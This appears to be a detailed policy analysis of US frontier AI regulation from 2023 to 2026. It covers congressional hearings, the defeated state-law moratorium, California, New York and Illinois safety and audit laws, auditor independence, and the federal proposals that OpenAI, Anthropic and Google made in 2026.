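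In 2023 Dario Amodei had asked the Senate to make tests compulsory without waiting for more evidence. Anthropic's new condition was weaker, but the company was already reporting some evidence that might meet it. Its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic also found that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had published online, answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic didn't think R1 was a direct national security threat yet, but it expected far more powerful systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

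| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Exempt companies that join a federal partnership | Displace them with a national framework | No request for preemption among its national security proposals |
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the results | Build the capacity now; require tests if evidence of critical risk emerges |
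| Role of the Commerce Department | Run the partnership, perhaps through a changed AI Safety Institute | Develop tests, guidelines and benchmarks | Keep the AI Safety Institute and expand its work |

Meta's main concern was again open models. Platformer reported that Meta told the White House that export controls on them would take the United States out of the race with China and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta warned about the cost of fragmented state rules. Meta's complaint about state law was therefore close to those of OpenAI and Google, though the three companies disagreed about how freely to publish models.

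Platformer, whose author disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic, also reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's and never in Meta's. The count for OpenAI is too low, since its submission mentions the AI Safety Institute and refers twice to safety and security policies or standards. Counting the word is a poor way to compare what the companies wanted, because Anthropic mostly wrote about national security instead.

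### Altman calls prior approval "disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described Altman's audience as "largely friendly and deferential". The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

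Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, opened by attacking the Biden administration for preparing the way for audits, risk assessments and certifications. He said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He wanted Congress to copy the light regulation of the early internet and promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes some rules while companies test new products.

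Cruz later asked how much it would harm America's chances to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025, official transcript).

He added that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that restricts any of these will lose users to better products from elsewhere. Su agreed. Smith said the country had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. Intrator objected to a patchwork of rules.

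Cruz's question contained two misleading comparisons. The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins before Newsom vetoed it, and the final text did not make developers wait for the state's permission. Cruz described the bill as "overwhelmingly defeated" and said it would have created a California DMV, the state's vehicle licensing department, for registering AI models.

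Altman told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OpenAI's new products often reached Europe late because of a "long process before a model can go out". The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, so any delays must have come from other laws, such as those on data protection, or from the company's own preparations.

### Two meanings of "standards"

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses whether the United States needed NIST to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith added that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted" but not necessarily where they originate, and Cantwell accepted the correction.

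Cantwell's examples were HTTP and TCP/IP, the technical conventions that let computers exchange information over the internet. Standards of this kind help different companies' products work together, so a witness could support everything she described without accepting any limit on what a model may do. In 2023, by contrast, Altman had proposed safety standards, including tests that a model had to pass before release.

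Cruz warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulation and said the EU's standards had killed its technology industry. Altman said he was nervous about setting standards too early but was happy for a government body to adopt them once the industry had worked out what they should be.

Cantwell also wanted to move fast. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, emphasises the worldwide adoption of American AI. She complained that the previous Congress had failed to pass several of the committee's bills, including one on standards that she had sponsored with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican.

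Young later asked Smith whether other countries would write their own standards if the United States did nothing. Smith said this had happened with privacy. Congress never passed a national privacy law, so most sizeable American companies now follow Europe's rules at home. "You must do something," he said, and recommended a lightweight approach. He didn't specify what safety duties a federal law should include.

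### What had changed since 2023

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he "learned more about how the world works".

He then compared AI to air travel, where people board a plane without testing its safety themselves. The comparison supports regulation more than he may have intended, because an American airliner needs government certification before it can carry passengers.

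John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders could help check a company's own tests. Altman called outside testers a "critical part" of OpenAI's process and said they found problems its staff had missed. When Hickenlooper asked Smith which independent teams reviewed Microsoft's Copilot products, Smith described OpenAI's internal process, a safety board the two companies ran together, and Microsoft's own board and red teams, none of which was independent of both companies.

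| Question | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should powerful models need permission? | Yes, from an agency that could withdraw it | A "heavy handed prior approval" process would be "disastrous" |
| Who should develop safety standards? | A new federal agency | Industry first, with government adopting them later |
| What should outside experts do? | Audit whether models meet the agency's standards | Test models, which he supported when asked about a voluntary scheme |
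| Is self-regulation enough? | No | No |
| Which government should make the rules? | Federal, with international cooperation | Federal, through one "light touch" framework |

Altman could fairly say that he had objected only to a badly designed licensing process. But he didn't offer the committee a better one, and most of his answer was about the downsides of restrictions.

In 2023 Altman told Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence. In March 2025 OpenAI's Lehane told the White House that American companies were approaching it. That should have strengthened the case for licensing, though Altman might have argued that it was still premature.

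Microsoft's change was at least as large. In 2023 it had published a plan for licensing highly capable models and the data centres that ran them. At the May 2025 hearing, Smith warned against preapproval in general, not just heavy-handed versions.

The companies had been more consistent about state law. When Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about a patchwork of state regulation, Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. OpenAI had made the same argument against SB 1047.

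### The ten-year moratorium

In May, House Republicans went much further than OpenAI had asked in March. They added to Trump's tax and spending bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulated AI models and systems. The moratorium exempted some laws, including those that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill on 22 May.

The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so Tarn might have had no deadline for reporting incidents. Supporters argued that Congress needed time to write a national law before the states made one impossible. But a ten-year ban would have given companies little reason to help Congress finish quickly.

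The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve the moratorium. OpenAI's request in March was narrower, covering only rules on frontier model security and only companies that joined the federal partnership. Altman had called for a single federal framework, which the moratorium did not provide.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that was changing so fast. He instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce serious risks. He accepted preemption of state laws in principle, but only in exchange for such a federal duty. That duty was much lighter than the pass-or-fail tests he had asked for in 2023.

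In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the provision so states that regulated AI could lose some federal broadband money. This change helped the provision qualify for the procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version, but she withdrew her support within about a day.

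On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed.

When the White House published its Action Plan later that month, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing but said the country still needed transparency standards for AI development. Supporters of preemption tried again in the annual defence bill, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they failed after broad opposition from both parties. In December Trump signed an executive order directing officials to draft a national framework for AI policy.

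### California drops its audit clause

State legislators could therefore keep working on AI bills. Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and build a public computing cluster. In July, after Newsom's expert group had published its report, Wiener added requirements for large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. He also added annual outside audits starting in 2030, four years later than under SB 1047.

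Amendments in September removed the audits shortly before the legislature passed the bill. Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Developers covered by the law must:

- Publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. This duty applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
- Publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The larger developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
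- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Avoid retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The reporting duty doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators. If Tarn used none, it could say so and release the model. The larger loss was the check on whether Tarn followed its own framework. An auditor would probably have found out if managers quietly ignored one of the framework's rules. Under the law that passed, the state depends much more on an employee reporting the breach or on something going visibly wrong.

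Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after legislators had removed the audits. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress acted. The bill closely resembled what Anthropic had proposed during the SB 1047 negotiations, in that developers choose the contents of their own frameworks and the state enforces honesty about them. It also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, a limit Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested in 2024.

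In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI's Lehane suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU Code makes outside testing the default for the most capable models, and the AI Act behind it is enforceable. A federal testing agreement, by contrast, is voluntary and might not cover a company's security or how it decides to release a model.

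OpenAI got only a small part of this. SB 53 lets the state accept incident reporting under federal rules instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict or substantially equivalent. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed the way it allowed for harmonisation with federal rules. Meta, which had also preferred federal rules to state ones, called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation.

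### New York's RAISE Act loses its audits, then its release ban

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. It originally required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the version the legislature passed in June did not.

That version was still stricter than SB 53 in one respect because, like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

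Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December. The agreed amendments replaced much of the text with duties modelled on SB 53, removed the release ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

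| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the audit clause stood | July 2025 amendments: yearly audits from 2030 | Bill as introduced in March 2025: yearly audits |
| When legislators removed it | September 2025, before the final votes | Before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 |
| What remained | Published frameworks, disclosure of any outside evaluation, incident reports | Published frameworks, incident reports, a state oversight office |

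Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that the RAISE Act was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Bores rejected this criticism because the bill covered only developers that had spent very large sums on training. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the amended law when Hochul signed it, but still asked for federal legislation. The state laws that the companies supported in late 2025 did not require audits or give the state power to refuse a release.

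### Hawley and Blumenthal propose compulsory federal tests

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons and classified testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the programme before deploying them and hand over information about their systems on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

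OpenAI and Google had asked in March that each developer be allowed to decide whether the government tested its models, and compulsory tests would have removed that choice.

The bill came closer to requiring approval before release than either state law did, but it didn't specify what test result would keep a model off the market. Tarn would have to submit its model and cooperate with the tests. If it did, it wouldn't face the fine for refusing to take part, even if the government found that the model could disable water plants. The Energy Department would use what it learned to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, which might include licensing.

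This sequence has some merit, because officials would learn which tests worked before Congress made releases depend on them. The risk is that a dangerous model appears during those years, when evaluators can only describe it. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

### Campaign money

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favoured national AI rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations didn't represent a formal OpenAI position. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025.

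Meta also created committees, including one for state politics in California, to support candidates who shared its views on AI. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million to this work. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption without strong federal rules.

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first public target. Hochul had not yet signed his bill, and legislators in other states could see that sponsoring a similar one might bring a well-funded campaign against them.

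## Illinois and California write auditing into law, 2026

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, ten months after California's legislators dropped the audit clause from SB 53. Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

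On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405. These laws regulate auditors, but neither makes a developer hire one.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that exceed both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, the same thresholds as in California. The compute total includes later fine-tuning, and revenue includes that of affiliates.

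The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets both tests, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act. As under SB 53, the company must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's internal use of its models. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

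This is a compliance audit. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but the act doesn't say how much danger is too much. So Tarn, the invented developer whose model can attack water plants, could pass the audit with a weak framework.

The ban on misleading statements brings the audit a little closer to assessing the safety of the model itself. If Tarn told the public that its safeguards reliably stopped attacks on water plants, and its own tests showed otherwise, the auditor would have to consider whether the statement was misleading. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. If the sales department regularly overruled the safety chief, for example, the auditor could properly include that in the report.

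The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit doesn't directly cover it. Yet Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they require audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

### Who may audit, and who reads the report

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. The state doesn't approve auditors in advance, and the act sets no penalty for careless ones.

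The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act doesn't mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that it must test a promised safeguard to check whether Tarn had installed it, but Tarn could dispute that.

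Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must normally describe the kind of information it removed and why. State officials also get only the redacted version. The act exempts any full copy they hold from public-records requests but gives them no express right to demand one. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the unredacted report.

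The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company violates the act if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, but not if it ignores the auditor's recommendations. For Tarn, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum first penalty would be 0.05% of annual revenue. A published finding that Tarn had broken its own framework might cost it more in lost customers, or in court if someone was later hurt. The act doesn't let injured people sue for a violation, but it preserves their rights under other laws.

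Illinois also requires registration, starting a year before the audits. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act doesn't give officials the power to refuse permission on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous.

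### California approves auditors but requires no audit

SB 813 creates a kind of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must disclose the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

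The final text of SB 813 defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It doesn't require an IVO to audit legal compliance, although CIO Dive reported that the bill establishes how these organisations can assess compliance with state law. An IVO could therefore tell Tarn that its framework was too weak, which an Illinois auditor has no duty to do. But the law includes a provision that no developer has to hire an IVO.

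AB 1405 regulates a wider group. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

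| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer hire an outsider? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What does the outsider examine? | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | The risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who vets the outsider? | The developer, under the act's rules | The state, on application | The state keeps a register and can remove names |
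| Deadline for the state | None for approving auditors | Criteria by January 2028 | Register by January 2029 |

Under SB 813, a developer sued over harm can cite an audit carried out to a recognised standard, which the court must treat as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If an attacker used Tarn's model to shut down a water plant, Tarn could show the jury a favourable audit, and the people injured could show that the auditor had missed the danger. Tarn could probably have offered such evidence without SB 813, though the bill originally gave developers far more protection.

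### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 in 2025 on behalf of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. Under the bill, private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI models and applications. While a product was certified, people could recover damages for injuries or property damage it caused only if the defendant's misconduct was intentional. This protection would apply to both the product's developer and the companies that used it.

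An April 2025 analysis for the state Senate, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the bill would have prevented the family from suing either the company or the developer. According to the analysis, a company might avoid looking for dangers in a certified product so that nobody could later prove intent, and certifiers competing for customers would be likely to lower their standards.

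Consumer lawyers and digital rights groups opposed the shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. Another coalition doubted that any organisation, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the bill's requirements for certifiers.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Injured people would need evidence to overcome that presumption. Later versions dropped the presumption too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January 2026 version, which gave a new state commission the central role.

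| Version | Who would approve private verifiers | Developer's protection in court |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Attorney general | Near-total immunity for certified products |
| April 2025 amendments | Attorney general, with rules on conflicts of interest | Presumption of due care, which evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None |
| July 2026 amendments | State agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
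| Signed law | Government Operations Agency, without a commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The April 2025 analysis made a strong case against immunity. A certifier assesses a product at one point in time, but the developer keeps learning about its faults, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to act on what it learns. But without immunity, developers have much less reason to volunteer for an assessment. They may still want one to reassure customers or insurers, but SB 813 doesn't guarantee that any frontier developer will use an IVO.

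### What companies and trade associations said

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing. The analysis doesn't name Google or Meta among the Illinois bill's supporters, and it lists no position from any frontier developer on California's SB 813. Trade associations made most of the industry's case in California, and their letters don't show what each member wanted.

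OpenAI gave its reasons nine days after Pritzker signed the Illinois act, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane called the company's approach "reverse federalism". He would prefer a national law, but argued that until Congress passes one, states should copy each other's laws to create a national standard in practice. He said those laws should all include published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

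This was a large change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 partly because it was a state law, and for Lehane, who had asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state rules. By July 2026, three large states had passed similar laws and Congress had not overridden them, so supporting matching laws was a practical way to limit the differences between states.

The argument for matching laws has merit, because a company can write one careful framework for three states that require the same thing, while three conflicting sets of requirements would occupy staff who could be working on safety. But the laws match less closely than Lehane implied. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

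Reverse federalism also discourages any state from going further than the others. Lehane warned states against "mission creep" and wanted to leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts. If a fourth state told auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, OpenAI could object on those grounds. Lehane described the Illinois audit as verification of "key disclosures", but the auditor must also check whether the company follows its framework.

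Lehane's essay doesn't mention the separate Illinois bills to limit developers' liability, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted such limits as well as audits. It says that stronger federal testing would shift frontier safety towards preventing harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward", which is compatible with either keeping full liability or reducing it.

Anthropic's support for SB 315 fits its record better, although its position had also changed. In 2024 it wrote that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement for widely deployed models, but that nobody yet knew which standards to test against. By June 2026 it wanted more than SB 315 requires. It wanted evaluators to publish their own view of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with the report's overall assessment of the danger.

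The trade associations opposed most versions of SB 813. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress opposed it in 2025, when it would have given their members near-total immunity. TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and complained that industry might have too little say in the new certifying bodies. In 2026 the Chamber of Commerce argued that a seven-member commission could not know enough to set standards for every field that uses AI, including health care, finance and transport. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were planning different schemes.

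The final law meets several of these objections. It has no commission, requires the agency to follow existing professional standards where practicable, and gives engineers from competing AI companies places in the working groups that advise the agency. The Senate approved the last amendments 37 to 0.

### Are there enough auditors?

The associations' main argument against compulsory audits was that hardly anyone could do them. In a joint letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance had made the same three points more mildly.

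Assembly staff replied in 2025 that many firms already audited AI, largely because New York City requires audits of hiring software. They named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. They also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 80% of business leaders expected outside review to be integral to ensuring ethical AI use.

That doesn't answer the objection for frontier models, because checking whether a recruitment tool favours one group takes different skills from checking a developer's defences against biological misuse. The survey shows that executives expect audits, but it doesn't show that anyone is qualified to carry them out.

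A better reply is that Illinois needs few auditors. Only twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, and the state's thresholds may exclude some of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so yearly audits of a dozen developers would cost at least $12 million a year in total. A few specialist firms could do that much work, though their experts may also be busy testing models for the EU's Code of Practice.

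The Illinois audit's narrow scope also reduces the need for specialists. Much of the work is comparing a company's promises with its records, which experienced auditors from other fields can learn to do, though they would still need specialists to tell them whether a test report made sense. A law that required auditors to judge the safety of each model would require many more specialists, so the shortage of specialists is a stronger argument against that kind of law than against SB 315.

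Legislators also gave the auditing market time to grow. Illinois passed its law in May 2026 for audits that start in 2028. Auditors have more reason to hire and train people once they know they will have customers, as the research group interface argued in the EU.

The two states' timetables are poorly aligned, however. California's criteria for IVOs are due just as the first Illinois audits begin, and its register may open a year later. Illinois doesn't require auditors to have California's approval anyway, so its first auditors will have to rely on general auditing standards and their own judgement of good practice.

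A register could reduce the supply of auditors if it is expensive to join. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 registered auditors covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That might be too much for a small group of safety researchers, though a large accounting firm could afford it. California can avoid the problem by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

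The associations' objections were also hard to meet. They opposed compulsory audits because auditors had no professional framework, then opposed the bills that would create one. These positions are consistent if the associations wanted the framework to come from an international body instead of a state. But international standards can take years to agree on, and under the associations' approach developers would face no compulsory audits until then.

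### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

Illinois prohibits developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from making any payment depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on payment and also limits IVOs to charging reasonable market rates.

These rules prevent the crudest corruption, but the company still chooses its auditor. Suppose Tarn pays a firm $1 million a year and both expect the arrangement to last five years. Tarn can't withhold the first year's fee because it dislikes the report, but it can hire another firm the next year, so a harsh first report could cost the auditor the remaining $4 million. SB 315 also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm could sell Tarn consulting services while auditing it.

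An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job at the company they are auditing only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans relationships that would impair their independence. A long ban would rule out many experts, because many in the field have worked for developers. But the final rule allows an auditor to write a favorable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

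Financial auditors work under detailed standards and regulators who can end their careers, which weakens the defence that AI companies are only doing what all companies do when they choose and pay their own auditors. AB 1405 begins to build similar oversight by letting California remove an auditor from its register. Illinois relies more on publicity. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also disclose conflicts of interest and explain the methods, so a firm that approved a company shortly before a scandal would have trouble finding its next client. This works only if the redacted report reveals enough for readers to judge the audit.

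Pooled funding would weaken the financial tie between auditors and the developers they audit. Developers, the government or both would pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. In its June 2026 proposals, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, along with money for new organisations that want to enter the field. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the developers, who could otherwise regain influence over the auditors through the fund.

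Pooling the money doesn't help much if Tarn can still pick the friendliest auditor. A legislature could therefore also have a public agency choose each company's auditor, perhaps by lot from an approved list. Auditors would then have no reason to please Tarn to be rehired. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and could collect audit fees the same way.

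Assigning auditors depends on having enough qualified firms. With 20 on the list, the agency could rotate them and exclude any that had recently worked for the company, but if there were only three, all of them might already sell tests or advice to the developers they were supposed to audit. Illinois could let companies choose their auditors at first and assign them as the list grew, but legislators would have to amend SB 315, which contains no such step.

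## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed for federal law, 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for a federal law on frontier models. All three wanted outsiders to check developers' work, but they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was restricting new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had never created a licensing system.

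### Restrictions without a licensing law

In March the White House gave Congress a legislative framework for AI. Trump wanted a federal law that would supersede state rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, hoped Congress would send the president a bill that year. But Axios' *AI+ Government* described the framework as a "loose AI playbook" that exposed disagreements among Republicans.

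The administration had also tried to limit state laws without Congress. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when existing consumer law would override state rules on what AI models produce. The commission missed the deadline. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* that states therefore had to prepare for legal challenges without the explanation.

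On 1 June Trump signed another executive order, on advanced AI and national security. It set up a voluntary pre-release review in which developers notify the government of models that advance the state of the art in sensitive fields such as hacking, and give it early access to them. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the order as a pivot towards oversight of the most powerful models.

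Eleven days later the government stopped relying on volunteers. Anthropic halted access to its Mythos and Fable models on 12 June because of an export-control order. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Export controls normally limit what companies may send abroad, but American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. That may explain why Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, since it can't easily check the nationality of so many users.

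An order restricted Anthropic, but OpenAI agreed to its restriction under the threat of a similar order. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, because it hoped to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

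In practice, both companies needed the government's agreement before the public could use their models, but neither restriction was a licence in the legal sense, because no statute specified what the companies had to prove or set a deadline for officials. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating without established rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that the episode showed the need to address national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". According to MeriTalk, Congress's researchers reported in July that the government's disputes with Anthropic had raised questions about the government's authority to restrict AI providers.

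### OpenAI: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, before the restrictions on Anthropic. In March 2025 the company had asked for a "purely voluntary" federal partnership. It now wanted Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent institution and to require three kinds of outside check:

- CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, including how well their safeguards worked.
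- An independent auditor would check every year whether a large developer complied with federal safety requirements and followed its own framework.
- Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters that a test at release might miss, such as security, powerful models in internal use, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI.

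The annual audit is much like the one in Illinois's SB 315. The compulsory evaluation goes further than any of the state laws, but OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks, and the developer would publish the findings and its response before deciding whether to release the model.

Tarn, the invented developer, has a new model that can attack water plants. CAISI might confirm that the model's safeguards fail too often and advise Tarn to wait. Tarn could publish that advice, explain why it disagreed and launch the next morning. Few companies would want to do that, and the published warning would probably help anyone who later sued. But a developer in close competition might accept the embarrassment.

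Tarn might not have to wait for the advice. OpenAI wanted each evaluation to have a deadline, after which the developer could release its model "without penalty" if CAISI had run short of staff or equipment. A deadline is reasonable, because an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a release indefinitely. But a statute would have to count the time only from when CAISI had everything it needed from the developer, or Tarn could gain by handing over its model late.

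The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group that examined the blueprint provision by provision, concluded that the evaluation would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. It also found that OpenAI had left key terms undefined, including "severe risk", which determines what companies must evaluate and which whistleblowers the law protects. Such definitions can take years to settle. The institute pointed out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

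Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would report critical incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, so a company could argue that a similar attack did not have to be reported.

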